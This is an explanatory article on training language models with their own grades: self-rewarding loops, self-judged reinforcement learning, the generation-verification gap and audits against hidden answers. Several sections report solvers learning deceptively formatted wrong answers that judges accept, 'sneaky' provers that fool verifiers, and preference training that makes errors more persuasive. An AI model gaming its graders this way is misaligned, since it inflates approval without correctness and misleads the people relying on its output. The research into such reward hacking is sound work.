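# Language models as their own judges: self-play and self-judging in training without labels

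## How a model can be trained without an answer key

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. Many then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of tasks, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward has usually depended on people, who write reference answers or rate the model's output. Training without labels uses neither, so the reward must come from another source, and one option is to have the model grade its own answers.

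### What a program can check

The usual method with an answer key is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier systems trained a second network, a reward model, to predict human ratings. The newer method puts a verifier in its place, a program that settles correctness by rule. Averaged over prompts x and sampled answers y, training maximises

```
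v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)
```

where v is the verifier's score, π_θ is the model in training (a probability distribution over answers), and π_ref is a frozen reference copy. The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the copy, and β sets the price of drifting.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains where a program can check a model's answers. Algebra software or a proof checker such as Lean can check mathematics, unit tests can check code, a database can check facts, and the rules of a game determine who won. These domains suit reinforcement learning because they don't need a learned reward model, which only approximates what people want. Models trained against a reward model for long enough tend to exploit its errors, which raises the reward without improving quality (reward hacking). A rule-based verifier has no learned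 errors to exploit, but an incorrect program can still pass a weak set of unit tests.

Many tasks lack a verifier that works without an answer key. For most mathematics problems, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a recorded one, so somebody must already have solved the problem. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JURY-RL* that such answers are costly and limited in coverage. Essays and advice have no single right answer to record, and Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of actual use is open-ended work like this. In research, feedback comes late and the standard for a good result may become clear only after many experiments, as Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models trained on open-ended writing without a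 verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

### Judges, self-play and votes

A judge is a language model that scores answers. A reference-free judge scores them without access to a correct answer, and a self-judge is the model being trained or a copy of it. Developers often give a judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

In self-play, copies of one model, or one model in different roles, produce each other's tasks, opponents or rewards. Commonly, a proposer writes a problem, a solver answers it several times, and a judge or a verifier scores the answers. Training then needs no existing set of problems and, if a judge does the scoring, no answer key. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found that most stay in domains where a verifier exists, so much of this work still relies on a program to check answers to the problems the model writes.

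Majority vote needs no judge. The solver answers one question many times, and the training treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose that 7 of 16 samples give 24, 5 give 18 and the rest give various other answers. The seven samples that give 24 earn the reward, whether or not 24 is right. Researchers call this a majority vote even when, as here, the top answer has only a plurality. Several training systems use only this signal. It requires answers that a program can compare for equality, which rules out essays. Chen and colleagues say its main risk is reinforcing a popular wrong answer.

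### From scores to changed parameters

Two algorithms do most of the work of turning scores into training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model samples a group of G answers, 64 in the original experiments, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
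```

The mean and standard deviation (std) are computed over the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. To keep a single batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm limits how much any change in a token's probability can improve the objective, and it applies the KL penalty described above. For example, if two answers in a group of eight receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two rewarded answers each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58.

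Only reward differences within the group affect training, so a judge that adds the same bonus to every answer has no effect. The model also learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Motwani and colleagues use, leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, starts from pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences, with the loss

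```
L = −E[ log σ( β·log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x))
             − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]
```

x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the frozen reference. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and E averages over the pairs. If training starts from the reference, both logarithms are zero, σ returns one half, and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model's probability of y_w relative to y_l rises above the reference's. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change the parameters most.

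The formula doesn't require a person to choose y_w. DPO can use any judge that picks the better of two answers, and GRPO can use any that scores a group of answers. But neither algorithm can check whether the judge is right. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training methods in general "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function". It adds that human labels are noisy too, since about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of mathematical reasoning steps, are incorrect.

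### Why self-grading could teach anything

A model that grades its own answers receives no new facts, so self-grading can help only if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. In principle, many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation takes far less work than finding the factors. Motwani and colleagues argue that a writer has to search a vast space of possible texts, while a critic only has to rank the ones at hand.

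Song and colleagues gave the gap a measurable form in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Let u(x, y) be the true utility of answer y to prompt x, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Reweight the model's answers by the judge's scores, so that highly scored ones count for more. Then

```
gap = average u after reweighting − average u before
```

The simplest reweighting is rejection sampling, which keeps the answers that the judge accepts and discards the rest. Training on the kept answers moves the model towards their higher average quality. Measuring the gap between this average and the model's original one requires each answer's true quality, u, so researchers need an answer key for the measurement even when training doesn't use one.

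In this example, a model is right 40% of the time. Its judge accepts 90% of the right answers (the true-positive rate) and 30% of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). The middle column below shows the result for 1,000 answers. The last column shows the same model after training has raised the judge's false-positive rate to 90%.

| Out of 1,000 answers | 30% of wrong answers accepted | 90% of wrong answers accepted |
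|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 600 | 180 | 540 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 67% | 40% |
| Generation–verification gap | 27 points | 0 |
| Share accepted minus share correct | 14 points | 50 points |

In the middle column, the accepted answers score 27 points higher than the unfiltered ones. In the last column they are no better, although the judge now approves 90% of all answers. The bottom row, the judge–truth gap, shows how far approval exceeds correctness.

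Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the judge's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 3, so odds of 2:3 become 2:1. Because the improvement depends on the ratio, a judge can be lenient as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The result also depends on how often the model is right before filtering. On harder problems, where the model is right only 5% of the time, the same judge yields an accepted set that is about 14% right. The average improves, but most of the answers the model then trains on are wrong.

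If each round of training brought the model up to the accuracy of its accepted answers, and the judge's rates never changed, accuracy would climb from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real models do not keep improving like this. *Mind the Gap* found that the gap shrank to about zero within two or three rounds. A likely reason is that a judge's mistakes are systematic. It mostly accepts the same wrong answers in every round, so further filtering cannot remove them.

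The false-positive rate can rise in two ways. The solver may drift towards the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, which can happen even if the judge is frozen. A self-judge that shares the solver's changing parameters may also become more lenient. Experiments that check the judge against hidden answers have measured a rise in the false-positive rate. When the judge's signal stops tracking correctness, GRPO still rewards whatever separates accepted answers from rejected ones, which may be style. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 cases built around misleading length, formatting or tone. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the better answer only 36% of the time without a rubric and 75% of the time with one.

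### Where the gap exists

The gap is often absent. In tests of 2024 models, *Mind the Gap* found none in small models and almost none on trivia questions. Most models also failed to improve on Sudoku, even though a short program can check a completed grid instantly. A language model may therefore be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also ties the gap to the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both generator and verifier.

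Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, split the gap into three kinds: factual, computational and aesthetic. They studied the factual kind by teaching invented facts to four families of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and the difference mostly closed as exposure grew. So there is no gap while a model knows nothing of a fact, and little once it knows the fact well. The near-zero result on trivia probably reflects questions at those two extremes. After retraining on a changed fact, a model stated the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old, so as a self-judge it would reward both.

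For writing, Motwani and colleagues redefined the gap as the quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own, minus the quality of a single sampled answer. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters compare their own stories in pairs and pick an overall winner. Even at N = 2, the selected stories beat single samples, and the margin grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. Since stories have no answer key, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged which were better. The result therefore shows that the small models' choices agree with GPT-5.2's, which is weaker evidence of quality than agreement with readers would be.

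Two other results concern how much a model can improve on its own. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured the gap across pairs of models and found that it was usually largest when a different model did the verifying. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which the gap drives improvement. Progress slows as the gap shrinks, and some of the gap may remain unused at the end.

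### Two meanings of verifiability

So far, "verifiability" has meant how well the reward tracks correctness where no verifier exists. Researchers also use the word to mean how easily someone else can check the model's output. Training can improve either one without improving the other.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a model's solutions easier for people to check, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school problems with known answers. Training for correctness alone produced accurate solutions that people under time pressure found hard to evaluate. The researchers therefore trained a small verifier against a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that do. They wanted completeness, meaning that the helpful prover's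 solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution an adversarial prover can devise. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, but the prover ended up less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, 2026) avoided the legibility tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own, but the study did not test whether people found them easier to check. Both projects used known answers throughout, so neither trained without labels.

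Ordinary post-training does not produce this second property. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written justification helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In Tulu3.1-8B, accuracy on grade-school problems rose by as much as 56 points over post-training, while the usefulness of the justifications barely changed. They also examined wrong answers that had fooled a model rater that saw only the answer. Reading the justification let raters catch 72% of these before DPO and 60% after it. Training on preferences had made the wrong answers more persuasive, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on a judge reading them.

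### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage, the other property at issue in unlabelled training, is the range of tasks that have a usable reward and on which the trained model performs well. Many papers also use "coverage" to mean pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so the two are easy to confuse. If R(x) is the chance that one sample solves problem x, then pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − R(x))^k over all problems.

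Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy (pass@1) rises. If a base model solves each problem in a set on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. If, after training, it solves 60% of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest, its pass@1 rises to 54% and its pass@100 falls to 60%.

Milder versions of this occur even when the reward is sound. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over K samples but not pass@K, and interpreted this as training making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the Qwen model rarely solved before training, the model's pass@1 rose from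 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Part of the dispute over whether training widens what a model can solve comes from measuring this by pass@k with a large k, which also counts lucky guesses. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave an untrained model, with its thinking mode off, 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems. The model reached the right final answer at least once on 48% of the problems, but produced reasoning that a judge accepted as valid on only 16%.

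Pass@k measures coverage only on the benchmark's tasks, while coverage in the wider sense includes tasks outside it. Cheng and colleagues found that improvements did not spread reliably to such tasks. Training on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, and adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding without improving everything else.

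## Self-Rewarding Language Models and RLSR, where one model answers and grades

A model that can grade its own answers can supply the preference pairs that DPO needs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a training loop on this idea with the open model Llama 2 70B. Many later systems extend the loop or use it as a baseline.

### The self-rewarding loop

The loop begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The examples came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The first set held 3,200 instructions with their highest-ranked answers. The second held 1,630 examples of grading, each with an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or justifications, so a model fine-tuned on the first set wrote them. The researchers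 kept only the gradings whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Training on both sets produced the first model, M1.

Each later iteration has five steps:

1. A proposer writes new prompts after reading eight examples.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the loop averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, unless they tie.
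5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model does the answering and grading in the next iteration.

Training M1 on 3,964 pairs built from its own grades produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 pairs built the same way produced M3. Only two of the study's three iterations use self-grading, since the first is ordinary training on human examples.

Under the grading prompt, an answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expertly tailored to the question. No point depends directly on whether the answer is true. Before any training on grading examples, the model put pairs of answers in the same order as people 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but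 only 26.6% of the time with one that described five levels of quality to choose from.

The self-rewarding model relied on several outside sources. People supplied the answers and rankings behind M1. The proposer was Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had tuned on more than a million human annotations. Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training. The human rankings were particularly important. When the researchers left out the grading examples based on them, the model did not always follow the scoring format, and its scores tended to converge on 4. The loop could then form only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting models improved much less.

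The table shows the results with the grading examples included. The win rate is the share of 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark on which GPT-4 chose the model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the latest training data | People | M1's grades | M2's grades |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings, pair by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
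| Average answer length, relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward length. A small human check supports the rest of the gain. The researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and the later models did better.

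The judge's accuracy also rose with each round. This was the most novel finding, since none of the self-made data resembled a grading exercise. Most of the improvement, however, came from the human-ranked grading examples, which had raised the judge's agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-graded rounds added three points. The test also used answers written by people, whereas in training the judge graded the model's own answers.

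The gains were largest in areas such as writing and role-play. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little in conversation, and scores on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

### Self-judging where checking is easier

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested self-grading on problems where a program can measure how often the judge is right. Its method, also known as RLSR, uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs.

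One task was Countdown, in which the solver must combine some given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Checking it takes two operations and a look at the list of numbers, but finding it takes a search, since there are 7,680 ways to order four numbers, join them with the four operations and place the brackets, though many of these are equivalent. The other task was integration. A proposed answer can be checked mechanically by differentiating it, while finding one may require an ingenious substitution.

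The solver was Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with GRPO. A frozen copy of the same model judged each answer correct or incorrect. The judge received only the problem and the final answer, so the solver's surrounding commentary could not influence its verdict.

The researchers tried four grading prompts on Countdown while a verifier recorded whether each answer was correct. With every prompt, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong answers. Under three of the prompts, the solver then found wrong answers that the judge would accept, using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, even though the judge's parameters never changed. The self-reward diverged from the true reward, and the solver did badly on the evaluation puzzles.

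The fourth and most explicit prompt kept working throughout training. Self-judged training with this prompt improved on the starting model by about 20%, as did training on the verifier's reward. This is good evidence that a small model can supply a usable reward on a task that is easy to check. But the researchers developed the prompt by trying to reduce false positives, and they needed a verifier to count those. On a task without a verifier, they would have had to judge the prompt by the self-reward alone, which rises with reward hacking as well as with real improvement.

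On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The model was initially right on about 54% of problems, ignoring formatting errors. At those rates, about 91% of the answers the judge accepts are right, so it is not surprising that the solver kept improving despite the judge's errors. The measured false-positive rate crept up during training, but this may overstate the problem, because the verifier could not parse some correct answers that the judge accepted.

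Simonds and colleagues then had the model write its own practice problems, using LADDER, a method from the same group, to generate 9,000 variants of questions from the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The same 7-billion-parameter model solved them and a frozen copy graded the solutions. Its exam score improved by 8% to 43%, compared with 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The exam has 20 questions worth five points each, so the lead over GPT-4o is less than one question. Because the practice problems were modelled on the exam, the result is weak evidence of progress on other kinds of integral.

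Progress then levelled off, and the researchers thought the frozen judge's limits were probably the cause. A stronger judge allowed more progress. With GPT-4o grading, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model, improved from 50% to 67%. This solver scored higher on the exam than GPT-4o even before GPT-4o began grading it, so a judge can help a solver that is better at the task than it is. However, the model in that experiment was no longer grading itself. Another way past a frozen judge's limits is to train the judge alongside the solver, as J-Zero later did.

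### Why the grades stop separating good answers from bad

In the self-rewarding loop, the judge changes every round because it is also the solver. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how this affects grading errors. They ran the loop on a safety task with Llama-3.1-8B and used GPT-5's verdicts as the reference. At the start, the self-judge agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers. Over three iterations, the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%.

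The researchers then repeated the training with some of the judge's correct grades flipped at random. When initial agreement was about 81%, answer quality hardly changed. When it was about 72%, quality fell by 13.3 points. To separate the immediate harm of the wrong grades from the harm the loop added, they compared two runs at 72% agreement that shared their first update. After that update, one model continued to grade itself, while a frozen judge graded the other. By the third iteration, quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points in the self-grading run and by 0.1 in the other, so nearly all of the damage came from updating the judge on its own mistakes.

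Zhu, Jiang and colleagues stress that when improvement turns into decline depends on the model and the task. Agreement with GPT-5 is also an incomplete measure of a judge. Because 89.9% of the answers were good, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the actual judge did, even though its verdicts would have been useless for DPO training.

Grades can become less informative even when the judge makes no new errors. On a five-point scale, better answers get more top scores, so more of them tie. The remaining differences are small and can come from sampling noise. If the loop averages three grades per answer, raising one grade by a point raises the average by a third of a point. That may be enough to rank one of two equally good answers above the other, and DPO then trains on that preference as if it reflected a real difference in quality.

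Answers to the same prompt also grow more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop with Llama-3.1-8B and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected answers. Over four iterations, the difference between the two scores shrank ninefold. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the parameters, shows why this matters:

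```
∇L = −β · (1 − σ(r)) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

Here r is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The first term in the brackets is the parameter change that would make the chosen answer more likely, and the second is the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, the changes nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing. The loop can't just drop the rejected answers, either. Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with full marks as ordinary fine-tuning examples and saw no improvement.

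### Attempts to keep the grades informative

One response is to train the judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model answers a prompt, grades the answer several times, and then compares the gradings. The gradings it ranks highest and lowest become a DPO pair for training the judge. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest of the high-scoring answers and rejects the longest of the low-scoring ones. Over four iterations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The plain self-rewarding loop, with the same length control, reached 35.5%. Both methods started from Yuan and colleagues' human-ranked grading examples.

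How much the judge improved is less clear. After four iterations, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of pairs in one test, compared with 53.0% for the plain loop's judge and the 50% expected by chance. In a second test, on pairs that each judge had picked itself, both agreed with GPT-4 about 64% of the time. The scores also bunched together even more. When the model compared two gradings, it initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The last two iterations trained only the solver.

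Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, instead reduced the weight of doubtful grades. If two answers are equally good, the model's ranking of them will probably change from one iteration to the next, so an unstable ranking is a sign of noise. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, graded poorly when they had to follow a written prompt. CREAM therefore scores an answer by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the initial model was. The current model and its predecessor each rank five answers in this way. If C is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, the loss is

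```
L = C · L_DPO(best over worst) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(worst over best)
```

With C = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With C = 0.5 the terms balance, and training favours neither answer. Two rounds of the self-rewarding loop cut Llama 2's average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. With the stronger Llama 3, the loop did not lower accuracy, and CREAM raised it by about three points.

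A stable ranking can still be wrong. CREAM's agreement with the true order of answers was at most 70%, and a mistake shared by two successive models keeps its full weight. A later audit checked a self-judge against hidden answers.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (ICML 2026) makes the two answers in a pair more different without changing the grades. The method takes the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. To get better chosen answers, it trains a temporary successor on these pairs and adds the successor's answers to the candidates. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for the standard loop with a similar amount of compute.

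The old rejected answers accounted for most of the gain, since they alone brought the win rate to 29.1%. They guarantee a contrast, but DPO reinforces any difference between old and new answers, which could include length and style as well as quality. The advantage also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-70B, it was less than one point, or about three after correcting for length.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces scores, which can cluster at the top of a scale, with comparisons. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, reversing the order in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted for length. The judge's reward is +1 if a verdict agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. GRPO trains the model in both roles at once, without starting from human-ranked examples.

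On AlpacaEval 2.0, SERL raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen3-8B from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the judge's reward, the model reached 54.5%. Ou and colleagues also trained it with the original self-rewarding loop, but without the human seed data. The model then scored 51.3%, slightly below its starting score, which suggests that the human examples were essential to the earlier success. Rewarding a judge for consistency does not remove a bias that all its verdicts share. When the researchers stopped reversing the order of the answers, the judge came to prefer whichever answer was second.

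Apart from CREAM's benchmarks, most of the evidence for these gains is that a model from the GPT-4 family preferred the new answers. This is weaker evidence than the match with a verifier on Countdown.

### Preference for its own answers

Language-model judges tend to favour their own output over that of other models, which is called self-preference bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to measure, because a model may rate its own text highly when the text is in fact better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the rank each judge gave its own medical answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the order of the answers and how generous each judge was overall.

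The judges' bias toward their own answers was no weaker when they worked without a rubric. Showing them which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so it does not depend on knowing the author's name. Judges also favored answers from their own model family about as much as their own, so replacing a self-judge with a closely related model would probably not remove the bias.

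When a model grades its own answers, the effect of a bonus in the grades depends on how training uses them. The candidate answers usually all come from one model, so a bonus they share equally cancels out when training compares them. With yes-or-no verdicts like those in RLSR, it may not cancel out, because even a small bonus can get a wrong answer accepted.

The bonus may also vary between answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If a self-judge favours the least surprising answers, training will push the solver towards the answers it was already most likely to write, and rarer correct answers could disappear. This is an inference from studies of evaluation, since the training experiments described here did not measure self-preference.

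## Testing a self-judge against hidden answers

Researchers can test a self-judge against hidden answers without relying on another language model's judgment. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts about questions with known answers. The solver and the judge never received those answers, which a program used only to measure how often each was right.

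### The audit

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both solver and judge on GSM8K. The solver ran with thinking mode off and had to return only a short record containing a final answer and a trace of its reasoning. Zhou suppressed the reasoning because Qwen3 models solve most of these problems when they can reason, which leaves a judge few wrong answers to accept. With reasoning suppressed, Qwen3-4B answered 21% of the 1,319 test questions correctly.

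In each iteration, the solver gave four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge read the question, the answer and the trace, then returned a score between 0 and 1. Its prompt told it to grade strictly and to solve the problem independently. A score of 0.5 or higher counted as acceptance. The solver was then trained with DPO on pairs of answers, one accepted by the judge and one rejected.

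Over two iterations, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, so the judge–truth gap reached 74 points. In runs of five iterations, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained about the same.

Zhou then froze the original judge and had it grade the solver's wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. As in the Countdown experiment, the solver had moved towards errors that an unchanged judge accepts. The accepted errors were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

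A control run replaced the judge's verdicts with the exact-match check and kept the rest of the training the same. The gap barely moved, and accuracy rose by about three points. This shows that the judge's reward, not DPO alone, caused the inflation. But even a perfect reward improved this solver very little in so short a run, so the flat accuracy under self-judging is weak evidence that self-judging cannot improve accuracy. The experiment is much better evidence that self-judging can inflate approval.

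### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap follows from three rates. Let a be the solver's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

```
acceptance = a · (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR

gap = acceptance − a
    = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR
```

In one of the three runs, the trained model's judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones. Accuracy was 20.2%, so the judge's acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.72. That puts the acceptance rate at about 92%, close to the three-run average of 94%.

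The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts everything. If both rates come from the same answers, this ceiling holds automatically, because acceptance cannot exceed 100%. Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, but that is true only of the version that uses accuracy from before training, since training might lower accuracy. The ceiling still shows where a large gap is possible. The table compares four settings. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K questions, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

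| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

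Gaps were small where accuracy was high. On GSM-Plus, however, the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers, and the judge still accepted more than half of them. A small gap on easy questions therefore does not guarantee that the judge will work on hard ones.

The judge's initial leniency also matters. Llama-3.1-8B, used as both solver and judge, at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy widened less than Qwen's. Model size made less difference. With reasoning suppressed, the gap was between 53 and 64 points for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

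Judges tend to accept too many answers even when nobody has trained a solver against them. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the same gap for 11 judges grading other models' answers. The gap was 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, 11 to 22 on MMLU Pro (harder multiple-choice questions), and 23 to 36 on writing tasks, where human preferences served as the ground truth.

For training, the important quantity is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) show mathematically that this difference scales the useful part of the reward in methods such as GRPO. It also matters for DPO. If the judge's verdicts on a right and a wrong answer to the same question are independent, the difference equals the chance that the judge accepts only the right answer minus the chance that it accepts only the wrong one.

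In Zhou's experiment, the difference fell from 31 points to 6. Before training, about 28% of accepted answers were right, compared with 21% of all answers, a generation–verification gap of seven points. After training, the figures were about 21% and 20%, a gap of one point.

Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones, which a solver can learn to exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on verdicts with random mistakes added. When the verifier rejected 5% of right answers, raising the share of wrong answers it accepted from 5% to 50% lowered the peak unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.878.

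### Other judges accept the same errors

The solver might have exploited a quirk of one judge. If so, a second judge would catch the errors. To test this, Zhou gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The figures below come from one run. "Separation" is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Separation, before → after |
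|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. Llama seems the least affected, but it also began rejecting more right answers, so its verdicts became nearly as uninformative as the self-judge's. The largest judge was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong ones.

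Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped little. After training, this ensemble accepted 55% of wrong answers, while Llama alone accepted 57%. If the judges had kept the same individual acceptance rates but made independent errors, they would have jointly accepted 47%. Over three runs, the ensemble accepted an average of 65%.

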